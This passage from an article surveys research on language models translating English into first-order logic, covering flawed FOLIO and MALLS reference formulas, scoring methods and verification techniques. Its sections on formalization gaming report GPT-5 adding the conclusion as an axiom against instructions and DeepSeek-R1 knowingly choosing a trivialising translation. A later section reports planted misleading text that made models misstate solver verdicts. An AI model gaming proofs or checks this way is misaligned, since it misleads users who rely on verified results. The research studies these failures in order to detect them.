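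Every model scored 11 to 14 percentage points higher on the Grade Grinder sentences than on the FOLIO sentences, although the Grade Grinder sentences are logically more complex. Almost half of the Grade Grinder formulas contain three or more connectives and quantifiers, compared with 23% of the FOLIO formulas, and 18% contain two quantifiers, compared with 1% in FOLIO. If models struggled with logic, one would expect them to do worse on Grade Grinder, so Brunello and colleagues suspect that many of FOLIO's reference formulas are wrong.

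There is another possible explanation, which is that the Grade Grinder sentences are more explicit. One sentence that the group wrote to resemble them is "Every tetrahedron to the left of a dodecahedron is also larger than it", which goes into logic almost phrase by phrase:

∀x ∀y ((Tet(x) ∧ Dodec(y) ∧ LeftOf(x, y)) → Larger(x, y))

The vocabulary also fits these sentences exactly, because the exercises were about a world of blocks from the start. Brunello and colleagues acknowledge that explicitness is hard to measure. The gap between the two datasets is therefore only indirect evidence of faulty references, and the group then looked for the faults directly.

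### Picking out the right formula

A model could score well on translation by recalling published pairs of sentences and formulas, or by swapping words for symbols without understanding the logic. The group designed two more tasks to test for this.

In the selection task, the model receives a sentence and up to nine formulas, and has to choose the one closest in meaning. One formula is the reference. A program randomly generates the others for the test by changing a single connective or quantifier, or by adding or removing a negation, so a model cannot have memorised the full set.

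o3-mini chose the reference for every Grade Grinder sentence and for 95% of the FOLIO sentences. The other three models scored between 88% and 98%, where guessing would give roughly 11%. Scores were about the same when a program turned the formulas back into stilted English, so the notation itself doesn't seem to be an obstacle.

The group also tried embedding models, which measure how similar two texts are by converting each into a list of numbers. These models scored only 44% to 76% at choosing among formulas, which suggests that a general resemblance between the sentence and the formula is not enough to pass.

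The ranking task is harder. The model has to order seven formulas by how close they are in meaning to the sentence:

- the reference
- a formula that is equivalent to it but looks different
- three formulas with a single change
- two versions of its negation

For "Tom likes every cat that is red", one version of the negation puts ¬ in front of the whole formula. The other is ∃x (Cat(x) ∧ Red(x) ∧ ¬Like(Tom, x)), which means there is a red cat Tom doesn't like. The model passes if it ranks the reference and its equivalent in the top two places and the two negations in the bottom two.

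o3-mini passed on 89% of the Grade Grinder sentences and 82% of the FOLIO sentences. The others did much worse. Qwen3-30B managed 57% and 66%, and GPT-4o-mini only 32% and 44%.

These results support the group's claim more strongly for o3-mini than for the other models. GPT-4o-mini translated 84% of the Grade Grinder sentences correctly but often failed to recognise that two formulas have the same meaning, so its translations may rely more on familiar sentence patterns. However, translation doesn't require ranking wrong formulas, so a poor ranking score does not make a translation less correct. In the selection task, models may also have remembered some of FOLIO's reference formulas, which are public, but that cannot explain o3-mini's perfect score on the Grade Grinder data.

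### Comparison with students

In their earlier study, Brunello and colleagues compared students' first attempts at translating 208 sentences from the Grade Grinder corpus with those of two small open models from 2024, both of which received the vocabulary. The students got 86.0% right, Llama 3.1 8B 87.5% and Gemma 2 9B 88.0%.

The overall scores are almost equal, but the students and the models had trouble with different sentences. The group ranked the sentences by how often students failed on them. Students' accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest sentences to 47% on the hardest, while the models showed no such decline. On a set of 29 fairly hard sentences, students scored 62% and each model scored 93%. Both models also translated the two hardest sentences correctly, but Llama failed on more of the easy sentences than students did.

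The models also made different kinds of mistakes from students. Every formula that Llama got wrong contained a syntax error, as did all but three of the formulas that Gemma got wrong. Formulas that the checking program could read were almost always right. This is useful in a pipeline because software catches syntax errors automatically, whereas a syntax checker would miss a student's mistake of swapping the names in Larger(a, b).

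The models did far worse than students on sentences with "at least". Students got 75% of these right, Llama 30% and Gemma 20%. Brunello and colleagues don't explain this, but the prompt may be partly to blame. "There are at least two cubes" requires a formula that says the two cubes are different things:

∃x ∃y (Cube(x) ∧ Cube(y) ∧ ¬(x = y))

The prompt banned ≠, the usual symbol for "is not equal to", so a model that used it by default would have made a syntax error.

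Matching an average student is a modest achievement, since the students are learning logic from a textbook. Comparing models with the trained people who write reference formulas would be more informative, and corrections to FOLIO have since made that possible.

### Errors in the reference formulas

In the 2026 study, both OpenAI models failed on 302 of the 1,565 FOLIO sentences in every run. Brunello and colleagues examined all 302 and found that the reference formula was wrong for 93 of them. For "Each building is tall", the reference states that each building is *not* tall. A subtler case is "Some musicians love music":

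- Reference: ∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music))
- o3-mini: ∃x (Musician(x) ∧ Love(x, music))

An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the reference is true as long as the world contains at least one thing that is not a musician, such as a chair. o3-mini's formula is correct, but the test marked it wrong.

Other references are incomplete. The reference for "In 2016, a new television series named Westworld debuted on HBO" is Debut(westworld, year2016). o3-mini added TVSeries(westworld), which the sentence states, and was marked wrong. Neither formula mentions HBO. Such an omission may not affect the result in FOLIO's own test, since another premise in the story may supply the missing fact, but it does when Z3 compares one sentence at a time.

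The 93 wrong references are about 6% of the FOLIO sentences in the test. If o3-mini translated all of those sentences correctly, its score would rise from 80% to about 86%. Wrong references account for less than a third of the sentences that both models always missed. The group calls 6% a conservative lower bound because it didn't check any sentence where either model matched the reference even once.

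In a more thorough 2026 audit, two reviewers went through all 275 entries in FOLIO's validation set and 100 entries from the MALLS test set, which people had supposedly already checked. They found wrong reference formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries and 42% of the MALLS entries. They also judged 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries to be ambiguous, and found that 8.4% of FOLIO's entailment labels were wrong.

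MALLS includes the sentence "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities." Its reference translation reverses the condition, so it means that every relaxing vacation includes both. Such errors probably arose partly because MALLS's instructions to its checkers treated →, ∧ and ↔ as sometimes interchangeable, although exchanging them usually changes the meaning.

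The error rates depend on the reviewers' judgement. The first version of the audit gave 39% and 36%, and the final version says further scrutiny could change the counts again. The reviewers made their corrections before seeing any output from the models they later tested, so they can't have adjusted the references to suit those models.

Corrected references raised the scores of three models by 11 to 23 percentage points. The best model, Google's open Gemma 4 31B, rose from 50.9% to 74.2% on FOLIO. It scored 82.7% on the FOLIO entries that the reviewers considered unambiguous.

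The corrections also make it possible to mark the original references in the same way as the models:

| Source of the formulas | FOLIO entries correct | MALLS entries correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 57.5% | 58% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.2% | about 86% |
| Qwen3-30B | about 59% | about 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | about 61% | about 57% |

(The "about" figures follow from the audit's estimates of how many entries a person would have to review to reach a given accuracy.)

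Gemma 4 was more accurate than the people trained in logic who wrote FOLIO's formulas, and far more accurate than the MALLS references, which GPT-4 wrote and people checked. This is probably the best evidence for the Udine group's view.

However, the comparison favours the models. They received a vocabulary taken from the corrected formulas, while FOLIO's annotators had to choose their own. Some of the annotators' errors were also just spelling mistakes, such as "Studen" for "Student", which can block a proof but don't show that the annotator misunderstood the sentence.

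### Entries and sentences

An error rate of 42.5% in FOLIO's reference translations seems to conflict with o3-mini's score of 80% on the dataset, because even a perfect translator should match only the 57.5% of references that are correct.

The two figures differ because they count different things. The Udine group scored single sentences, while the audit scored entries, and an entry can be a whole story. FOLIO's validation set has 73 stories, averaging about six sentences each, and 202 single-sentence conclusions, for a total of roughly 640 sentences. A story counts as wrong if any of its sentences is wrong or if its sentences use predicates inconsistently.

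The audit found about 117 wrong entries. If each contains one wrong sentence, about 18% of the 640 sentences are wrong. A perfect translator would then match about 82% of the references, which is close to o3-mini's score.

This calculation shows that the figures are compatible, but it doesn't show that o3-mini is nearly perfect. Some stories contain several errors. In one about a school club, the reviewers corrected at least three of the six premises. The two studies also used different parts of FOLIO, although the dataset's makers divided it at random. Suo and Emami found 16 wrong references in a sample of 150 premises, or about 11%. At that rate a perfect translator would score 89%, which would leave more of o3-mini's failures unexplained.

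Gemma 4 was wrong on 71 of the corrected FOLIO entries, about a quarter, so by the same arithmetic it got at least 71 of the 640 sentences wrong. Its accuracy per sentence was at most 89%.

For checking an argument, accuracy per entry is often more useful than accuracy per sentence, because one mistranslated premise can change the verdict. If errors were independent, a model that translates 95% of sentences correctly would get every premise of a six-premise argument right only 74% of the time. At 80% per sentence, that would fall to 26%.

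### Accuracy without a supplied vocabulary

All the scores above come from tests that gave the model a vocabulary. In the audit, that vocabulary contained the predicates used in the corrected formula. For the sentence about vacations, the model received Vacation, Relaxing, BeautifulScenery and EnjoyableActivities and only had to connect them.

Vossel and colleagues measured how much such a list helps. They fine-tuned Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model with 11 billion parameters, on about 36,000 pairs from MALLS and a similar dataset called Willow. They tested it on another 9,990 pairs, using Z3 to compare its formulas with the references. To avoid penalising small differences in naming, they also scored the formulas after a program had paired predicates with similar spellings.

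| What the model received | Equivalent to the reference | After pairing similar predicate names |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 38.8% | 54.8% |
| Sentence and the reference's predicates | 70.3% | about the same |
| The same, plus predicates from five other formulas | 69.1% | 69.2% |
| Sentence and predicates that a model predicted | 28.3% | 39.0% |

The irrelevant predicates lowered scores by only about one percentage point. A user therefore doesn't need to know exactly which predicates a sentence requires, and can supply one larger vocabulary for a whole text. Results got worse when a model predicted the predicates beforehand, because the translator then had to work with any mistakes in the list.

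The gap between 54.8% and 70.3% probably exaggerates how badly the model chooses predicates. The program can pair "HardWorking" with "Hardworking", but not with "Diligent", so a faithful formula that uses a synonym still counts as wrong. So does one that divides the sentence differently. This would also help explain why GPT-4o scored only 29% in this test after pairing, even with solved examples in the prompt.

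The 70.3% is uncertain for a different reason. Many of the references come from MALLS, where the audit found errors in 42% of the entries it examined. The model was trained on the same kind of data, so some of its matches may reproduce the dataset's mistakes.

Human reviewers can judge a translation even when its predicate names differ from the reference's. Suo and Emami had GPT-4.1 translate 150 FOLIO premises twice, once with the reference's predicates and once without. They also had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, translate the premises without the predicates. Their software could read 434 of the resulting formulas. A language model from a different family flagged possible errors, and an expert reviewed 121 of the translations, including all the flagged ones.

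They confirmed only 29 errors, about 7% of the translations, and 14 of these involved vocabulary. When the models chose their own predicates, 71% to 78% of their translations used a different vocabulary from the reference. Most of these differences were therefore harmless, or at least went unnoticed.

This extends the case for good single-sentence translation to models that choose their own predicates. But the 7% is a minimum, because the expert did not see every translation and the screening model may have missed some errors. Each premise also stood alone, so the test could not reveal predicates that change from one premise to the next, which was one of LINC's problems.

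### Longer sentences

The sentences in these tests are mostly short. Only 6% of the Grade Grinder formulas in the Udine study and 0.1% of the FOLIO formulas contain five or more connectives and quantifiers. Vossel and colleagues found that their model did better on shorter sentences, with a moderate correlation of −0.32 between sentence length and an exact match with the reference.

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, found a much steeper drop. They had three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, translate sentences from three machine-generated benchmarks, including ProofWriter. Between 66% and 74% of the translations matched the reference. The models then translated sentences from LongFaithCheck, a new benchmark that Clark and Katz designed with seven to ten predicates in each item. Only 23.1% of these translations were correct.

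Syntax errors account for much of the drop, since 1,288 of the 3,000 translations were malformed. But only about 40% of the well-formed translations were correct. On the Grade Grinder sentences, by contrast, small models rarely got the meaning wrong once the syntax was right.

It is unclear how far this applies to better models. Clark and Katz chose these three because they are cheap to run, and they wanted to compare ways of checking translations rather than measure the best translators. Larger models would very likely do better on the same sentences. Still, a high score on FOLIO doesn't measure how well a model handles sentences of this length, because FOLIO contains almost none.

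### The newest models

The leading models of late 2026 appear to have no published scores on translation into first-order logic. The best model tested on corrected references is Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and other models from 2025, but they scored the final answers rather than the formulas.

The closest results for newer models concern linear temporal logic, a formal language that engineers use to specify what a system should do always, eventually or next. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) compares six models on requirements written in ordinary English. GPT 5.2 scored highest on a single attempt, at 83%. When each model had three attempts and one correct formula was enough, Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 93%. With five attempts, four of the six models reached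 93%, and none went higher.

These scores are similar to those of o3-mini, but the comparison is loose because the two logics express different things and the texts differ. Newer models may well do better on first-order logic than any model tested so far. The scores for several attempts also depend on someone who can read the notation recognising the correct formula among the candidates.

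## The case that a valid proof can rest on a wrong translation

If a model mistranslates one sentence in twenty, a theorem prover can't identify which one, because it checks the proof but not the translation. Researchers who doubt that a proof is enough worry most about mistakes that make a proof easier to find, because the proof then succeeds and nobody has a reason to recheck the translation.

LINC's failures mostly went the other way. GPT-4 left out the fact that Harry is a person, so Prover9 could not apply the rule about people who read books. But suppose GPT-4 had instead dropped the word "person" from the rule:

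∀x ∀y ((Reads(x, y) ∧ Book(y)) → Gains(x, Knowledge))

This formula covers anything that reads a book, including a scanner, so it is stronger than the English. Given that "Walden" is a book, Prover9 can now prove that Harry is smarter. This verdict matches the dataset's label, so a test that scores only verdicts counts the translation as correct. Leaving a condition out of a premise can make new proofs possible, unlike leaving out the whole premise.

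### An experiment with Lean

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models exploit this gap. They use "formalization gaming" to mean a wrong translation that lets a proof succeed when a faithful translation would not. The term excludes mistranslations that block a proof, and it applies whether or not the model meant to cheat.

The question is more pressing now that models can both translate and prove in a single answer. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 managed this for only 10–15% of problems.

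Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO's validation set and 100 from the Multi-LogiEval dataset that took three to five steps of reasoning. Each model had to define its own predicates, write the premises as axioms in Lean, state the conclusion as a theorem, and prove either the theorem or its negation. If it could prove neither, it could answer Uncertain. When Lean rejected the code, the model received the error messages and tried again, with up to three attempts in total. The researchers ran the whole experiment three times.

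In the one-pass version, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. It worked under one of three sets of instructions:

- **Free:** the model decided for itself whether the answer was True, False or Uncertain.
- **Directed:** the prompt told the model to prove that the conclusion was true and, in a separate run, that it was false. The model could report failure.
- **Nudged:** the prompt added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and no longer included an example of reporting failure.

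The directed and nudged runs can reveal some wrong translations without a reference formula. Unless the premises contradict each other, a faithful translation can support a proof that the conclusion is true or a proof that it is false, but not both. If a model proves both, at least one of its two translations is probably wrong.

### No systematic gaming in one pass

The table shows the results on FOLIO for the one-pass version with the free instructions and for a two-stage version, in which the model had to finish the translation before starting the proof.

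| Model and method | Code that Lean accepted | Correct answers | Correct when the answer was True or False |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one pass | 98.2% | 85.3% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5, two stages | 81.6% | 69.9% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one pass | 94.6% | 86.6% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, two stages | 85.7% | 76.4% | 78.2% |

(The last two columns count only answers whose code Lean accepted.)

On Multi-LogiEval, GPT-5 answered 72.2% correctly in one pass and DeepSeek-R1 70.5%. Across all one-pass instructions and both datasets, Lean accepted at least 98% of GPT-5's code and 87–97% of DeepSeek-R1's. These acceptance rates include answers of Uncertain, where the code can consist of axioms without a proof, so they don't measure how often a proof succeeded.

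The models did not force proofs in one pass. With the free instructions, they answered Uncertain on about 43% of the FOLIO problems, although only 34% have that label. The directed runs test this more sharply. In FOLIO, 64.5% of the problems are not labeled True and 69.5% are not labeled False, so a model that made no errors and forced no proofs would report failure at those rates. GPT-5 reported failure on 65.7% and 72.2% of its runs, respectively, and DeepSeek-R1's rates were almost the same. With the nudge, GPT-5's rates fell slightly, to 61.7% and 67.9%.

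The models proved both the conclusion and its negation for 7 to 11 of the FOLIO problems, depending on the model and the instructions. Most of these cases came from faults in the dataset. In one story, James works in the lab, but he also neither works in the lab nor has a part-time job. Any conclusion follows from a faithful translation of those premises. After Kim and colleagues removed eight faulty problems, only four cases remained, all from GPT-5 with the nudge. On Multi-LogiEval, the models proved both for 3 to 11 problems. The causes included ambiguous questions, misplaced negations and real mistranslations.

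Kim and colleagues also had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judge the translations behind 124 wrong answers of True or False. It rated 95 of them faithful. A valid proof from a faithful translation can give a wrong answer only if the problem itself is flawed, so in each of these cases either the judge missed a mistranslation or the problem has a faulty label, an ambiguous question, or conflicting premises. Multi-LogiEval contains ambiguous questions such as "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?", which could be asking whether one thing implies the other or whether both happened.

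The judge considered the other 29 translations unfaithful. Of these, 17 were among the 49 wrong answers produced with the nudge, a hint that literal translation may not suffice, and 12 were among the 75 produced with the other instructions. The nudge may therefore have raised the share of unfaithful translations among the errors from 16% to 35%, though the counts are small. The most common fault was an axiom stating common knowledge that the text did not contain.

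One-pass gaming is rare as far as these tests can detect. Kim and colleagues checked only a sample of the correct answers, so a mistranslation that leads to the right answer is hard to find. A mistranslation can also go unnoticed when the answer is wrong. In one FOLIO problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" in the conclusion with the predicate Adores, so that Max admires the design instead of having made it. In its written reasoning, the model acknowledged the substitution and arrived at Uncertain, but its final answer was True, and the label is False. The judge did not notice the wrong predicate.

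### Fixing the translation before the proof

One precaution is to separate translation from proof, so that the model can't adjust the translation to suit the proof. In the two-stage version, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. In a second call, it received this code and the original English, with instructions to replace the placeholder with a proof and leave the axioms and theorem unchanged.

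Accuracy fell, as the table shows, and the answers became less stable. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all three runs for 94% of the FOLIO problems in one pass, but for only 72% in two stages. Many of the new errors were on problems whose premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. Over the three runs, GPT-5 wrongly answered True or False to such problems 13 times in one pass and 90 times in two stages. DeepSeek-R1 did so 12 times in one pass and 55 times in two stages.

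GPT-5 also ignored the instruction about axioms. It added new ones in 107 of 909 runs, or about 12%. Kim and colleagues set aside two cases that involved faulty problems and had the judge classify the other 105:

| What the added axiom did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Stated the conclusion itself | 59 |
| Stated common knowledge that the text does not contain | 17 |
| Stated something with no basis in the text or in common knowledge | 13 |
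| Contradicted the other axioms | 12 |
| Got a negation or a quantifier wrong | 2 |
| Nothing wrong | 2 |

If the conclusion is one of the axioms, the proof takes a single line and shows nothing. A proof from contradictory axioms also shows nothing. The 17 additions of common knowledge are less clearly wrong, because many arguments need such assumptions, as Harry's did. Readers would still want them marked as assumptions, separate from the premises stated in the text.

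GPT-5 seems to have added axioms as a last resort. It added them on 88 problems, and on 73 of these it did so in only some runs. The runs with an added axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the others. The experiment's design may have encouraged this. The second call asked for a valid proof, although many of the theorems had none, and as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the model had no way to correct the translation. It could still have answered Uncertain.

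DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms only twice, but it wrongly answered True or False 111 times in the two-stage runs. Most of the errors not caused by faulty labels must therefore come from the translations it wrote in the first stage. Kim and colleagues did not count these mistranslations, so their claim that such errors go undetected rests mainly on individual cases.

### Who won the most medals in Tokyo

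The clearest of these cases comes from a FOLIO story about the Olympics. One premise is "The United States won the most medals in Tokyo." The conclusion is "The United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games." The premise is about a place and the conclusion is about an event. To get from one to the other, a proof needs the fact that the Games took place in Tokyo, and a rule that connects places with events. With simplified predicate names, the rule is:

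∀c ∀p ∀e ((HeldIn(e, p) ∧ WonMostInPlace(c, p)) → WonMostAtEvent(c, e))

It means that if a country won the most medals in a place, and an event was held there, then the country won the most medals at that event. The story does not state this rule.

GPT-5 kept the distinction between place and event:

Premise: WonMostInPlace(US, Tokyo)

Conclusion: WonMostAtEvent(US, LastGames)

This is a faithful translation, but the conclusion does not follow without the rule. In the second stage, GPT-5 could have added the rule, but instead it added the conclusion, WonMostAtEvent(US, LastGames), as an axiom, and Lean accepted the proof. GPT-5 still answered Uncertain, apparently because it had identified the added axiom as illegitimate.

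DeepSeek-R1 used the same formula for both sentences:

Premise: WonMost(US, LastGames)

Conclusion: WonMost(US, LastGames)

DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that interpreting the premise as a statement about the event "would make the theorem trivial", but it used that interpretation. The proof succeeded, and the model answered True.

The dataset's label is also True. DeepSeek-R1 therefore got credit for a translation that assumes the conclusion, while GPT-5 lost credit even though its first translation was faithful. Software that compares the two stages finds GPT-5's extra axiom immediately. It cannot catch DeepSeek-R1's error, because DeepSeek-R1 changed nothing between the stages, and the judge did not flag that translation either.

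DeepSeek-R1's formal version leaves out the only real step in this piece of reasoning, although many readers would interpret the sentence about Tokyo the same way. The step would fail if the premise were about the 1964 summer Games, which Tokyo also hosted. Someone checking DeepSeek-R1's formulas would see nothing to question, whereas someone checking GPT-5's first translation would notice that a link is missing.

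Simple software can catch some of these errors. A comparison of the axioms before and after the proof stage found all 107 of GPT-5's changes, and a consistency test would catch the contradictions. A program could also flag any axiom that entails the conclusion on its own, which would catch both the axiom GPT-5 added and DeepSeek-R1's premise, but also some legitimate arguments that need only one premise. None of these tests would find the mistake about Max's design, because the formula looks normal.

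### From the verdict back to English

After the proof, many pipelines have a model tell the user what the solver found. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, measured how often this step changes the answer. They gave five small open models a formula without quantifiers and Z3's correct verdict on whether the formula can be true, then had them report the verdict. With neutral instructions, four models always reported it correctly. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, reversed it in 4 of 240 trials.

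The models did much worse when the researchers planted misleading text in the formula or in a note beside the verdict, giving the opposite answer in 61% of trials. In more than half of these cases, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly but still stated the wrong conclusion, so software that checked only the quoted verdict would have missed the error. A warning in the instructions reduced reversed answers to 14% of trials, but text written to get around the warning raised the rate again.

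Huang and Deng did not test the leading models, which may do better. In any case, a simple solution is to have a program print the answer that follows from the verdict, so that the model cannot change it. This works only if the formula is correct.

### Translating the formula back into English

The first step of the pipeline has no such solution. Brunello and colleagues note in their survey that provers can give only partial feedback on meaning, so any fuller check needs a language model or a person.

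Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, have a model translate in both directions:

1. The model translates a rule from English into a formula.
2. In a separate call, it translates the formula back into English, without seeing the original rule.
3. In a third call, it translates the new English into a second formula.
4. Z3 tests whether the two formulas are equivalent.

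All the calls use the same vocabulary, which the researchers prepared beforehand with a model's help, so Z3 can compare the formulas directly. If the formulas differ, a model reads both English texts and both formulas, decides which step first changed the meaning, and has that step redone. The system makes at most three repairs.

They tested the method on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. The table shows how often the two formulas were equivalent.

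| Rules | Model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step. It attributed the error to the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules, largely because it was prompted to check that step first. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 did the rest, the figures after repair rose to 90.7% and 94.7%.

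Some of the 26 rules that no repair method fixed needed a predicate that the vocabulary lacked, and others had nested conditions or numerical limits that depended on something else. Others contained exceptions. The model would describe an exception as if it were a separate rule, then translate that description into a formula with the opposite meaning.

Agreement between the two formulas is weaker evidence of a correct translation than it seems, because Z3 compares the first formula with one the model derived from it, not with the original rule. For example, the model might reverse the condition in "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities", as the MALLS reference does. An accurate translation back into English would be "Every relaxing vacation includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities". Translating that sentence accurately would produce the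 same formula again, and Z3 would report that the two agree. If both of these later translations are accurate, the check always passes, even when the first translation is wrong.

Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses an omission shared by both formulas. It can catch a mistake when the formula is so odd that the model misdescribes it. For example, the model might well translate FOLIO's faulty formula ∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music)) as "Some musicians love music", because nobody would normally write what the formula literally means. The model would then produce the correct formula in the third step, and Z3 would find a difference. Otherwise, a difference mainly shows that a rule is hard to translate, which makes an error in the first formula more likely but does not prove it.

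A small human check fits this reading. One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's translations without seeing Z3's results. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had minor errors. Most failures in this sample therefore did not indicate a translation error, and the difference between the two groups is small enough that it could easily be chance.

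To check against the original rule, Amrollahi and colleagues had a small language model compare it with the back-translation. After repair, the model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often for rules that failed Z3's test as for rules that passed. With results combined across both models and both sets of rules, the share among rules that passed was about 15% both before and after repair. The repairs therefore don't seem to have produced agreement simply by hiding errors. But the small model is unreliable on legal English, so the figure is a rough guide.

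Other researchers have changed how the formula is translated back into natural language. In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025), a program does this by fixed rules, so it cannot correct or add to what the formula says. If the formula leaves out a building that the sentence mentions, the building is also missing from the back-translation. The system then measures how similar the back-translation is to the original sentence. This is a crude test because a sentence with its condition reversed uses nearly all the same words. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), which deals with statements about computer programs, instead compares the two texts clause by clause in both directions.

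A back-translation also helps people who cannot read formulas, because they can compare it with the original English. It has to be literal, even where that makes it clumsy, because a fluent paraphrase may restore meaning that the formula lost and so hide the error.

### Asking about a particular situation

CLOVER, the system of Ryu and colleagues, returns to the original sentence at the point where round-trip checking does not. As with the sentence about red cats, Z3 finds a situation in which two candidate formulas differ, and the model decides whether the English is true there. For the sentence about vacations, two candidates might be:

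A: ∀x (Vacation(x) → ((BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x)) → Relaxing(x)))

B: ∀x ((Vacation(x) ∧ Relaxing(x)) → (BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x)))

In a situation with only one vacation, which is relaxing but has no beautiful scenery, A is true and B is false. The sentence is true in this situation, since it does not rule out other ways for a vacation to be relaxing, and this counts against B. The system also checks a situation where B is true and A is false, then compares the surviving formula with the next candidate.

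The questions are concrete, and a person with no training in logic could answer them. As a way of choosing between candidates, though, the method barely improved on a vote:

| How CLOVER chose a formula | Law school puzzles | Logic grid puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| From the largest group of equivalent formulas | 61.9% | 74.2% |
| By comparing situations | 62.8% | 75.4% |

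Ryu and colleagues added the comparison of situations because GPT-4o sometimes repeated the same mistake, so that the wrong formulas formed the largest group. The comparison can correct this only if at least one candidate is right. When every candidate contains the same error, Z3 finds no situation that separates them, so the system cannot use the comparison to choose between them. And if the model interprets "if" as "only if", the misreading that produced the wrong formula will also lead it to reject the right one.

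The method also doesn't check the vocabulary, which CLOVER fixes before it writes any candidates. In a sample of law school puzzles that Ryu and colleagues annotated by hand, CLOVER made almost no errors of logic or syntax. Most of its remaining errors came from preparing the problem, which includes choosing the vocabulary, from how it used the solver, or from the solver's limits.

### Sending doubtful formulas to a person

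A language model can also act as a judge that decides whether a formula matches a sentence. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), the audit that found errors in over 40% of the entries it examined, uses a judge to decide what a person should look at first.

The judge receives the sentence, the formula and a vocabulary that defines each symbol. It answers "yes" if the formula is correct, "no" if it is wrong, and "?" if it is unsure or the sentence is ambiguous. If it answers "no" or "?", it also writes a replacement formula, which the system adopts provisionally. A person then reviews the answers, starting with any in the wrong format, followed by "?", "no" and "yes".

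The auditors already had corrected formulas for both datasets, so they could calculate how much work this would save. The table shows the share of entries that a person would have to review before 90% of the dataset was correct.

| Starting formulas and order of review | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas, random order | 76% | 76% |
| New translations by Gemma 4 31B, random order | 61% | 29% |
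| Original formulas, order set by Gemma's verdicts | about 20% | about 5% |

Gemma approved about half of the entries in each dataset, and over 97% of those were correct. In FOLIO, it rejected only about 3% of the correct formulas. Reviewing the longest sentences or formulas first, which needs no judge, saved much less work.

The results depend on the judge. With GPT-4o-mini, even with its best prompt, a person would have to review about 46% of FOLIO to reach the same accuracy. Across the three models the auditors tested, about 90% of the approved entries in FOLIO and MALLS were correct, by calculation from their averages. When a judge answered "no", the replacement was right only about half the time, so a reviewer should check the correction before accepting it.

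The auditors tried two prompts meant to make the judge more sceptical. One warned against false confidence, and the other told the judge to assume the formula was wrong until it had searched for flaws. Both did significantly worse than neutral prompts. A checklist of separate properties also did worse than asking only for a verdict.

The main weakness of this approach is that the judge approves some errors. These go to the back of the queue, so a person who stops after 20% of the entries never sees them. If 3% of the approved FOLIO entries are wrong, that is about four out of roughly 140. This may be acceptable for cleaning up a dataset, but in a single argument, one such error could be in the premise that the conclusion depends on.

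A judge is more likely to approve a wrong formula if it misreads the sentence in the same way as the translator. The auditors also tested a version in which the model discarded the original formula, wrote its own and then judged it. Averaged over the models and datasets, 84% of the formulas a model approved were correct when it had written them itself, compared with 93% when it judged the original formulas. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it includes the Grade Grinder sentences, whose original formulas were all correct.

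Models from different developers tend to make different mistakes, so using a different model as the judge should reduce shared misreadings, but it does not eliminate them. Kim and colleagues used Claude to judge the work of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and it still accepted the translation of the sentence about Tokyo. In six of the 50 judgements they checked by hand, Claude had missed an error, such as the substitution of one predicate for another. Its task was harder in one respect, because the models had invented their own predicates and it had to work out what each one meant.

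When they calculate the savings, Brunello and colleagues also assume that the reviewer never makes a mistake. In the audit, two people trained in logic disagreed on 9.1% of the FOLIO entries about whether the original formula was correct, and settled these cases by discussion.

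## How translations are scored

GPT-4 scored about 52% in one paper and about 80% in another mainly because the papers measured different things. The 52%, from the FOLIO paper, is the share of conclusions for which GPT-4's formulas led a prover to the right entailment label. The 80% is the average similarity between GPT-4's formulas and the reference formulas. *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the MALLS paper, reports it as 79.9% on sentences from FOLIO, although Brunello and colleagues describe it as a score on MALLS. Both scores therefore come from FOLIO, so a difference between datasets can't explain the gap.

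GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 also differs greatly between the two measures. It was 1.3 percentage points by entailment labels (51.7% against 50.4%) and 37 points by similarity (79.9% against 42.9%). Different prompts may account for part of this difference.

### Agreement with entailment labels

Scoring by entailment labels needs no reference formulas, and the model may use any vocabulary, provided it does so consistently.

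FOLIO's story about Tom the wild turkey, who belongs to none of the first five types, shows how a wrong translation can pass. Suppose a model translates everything correctly except that it reverses the opening premise, which lists the six types:

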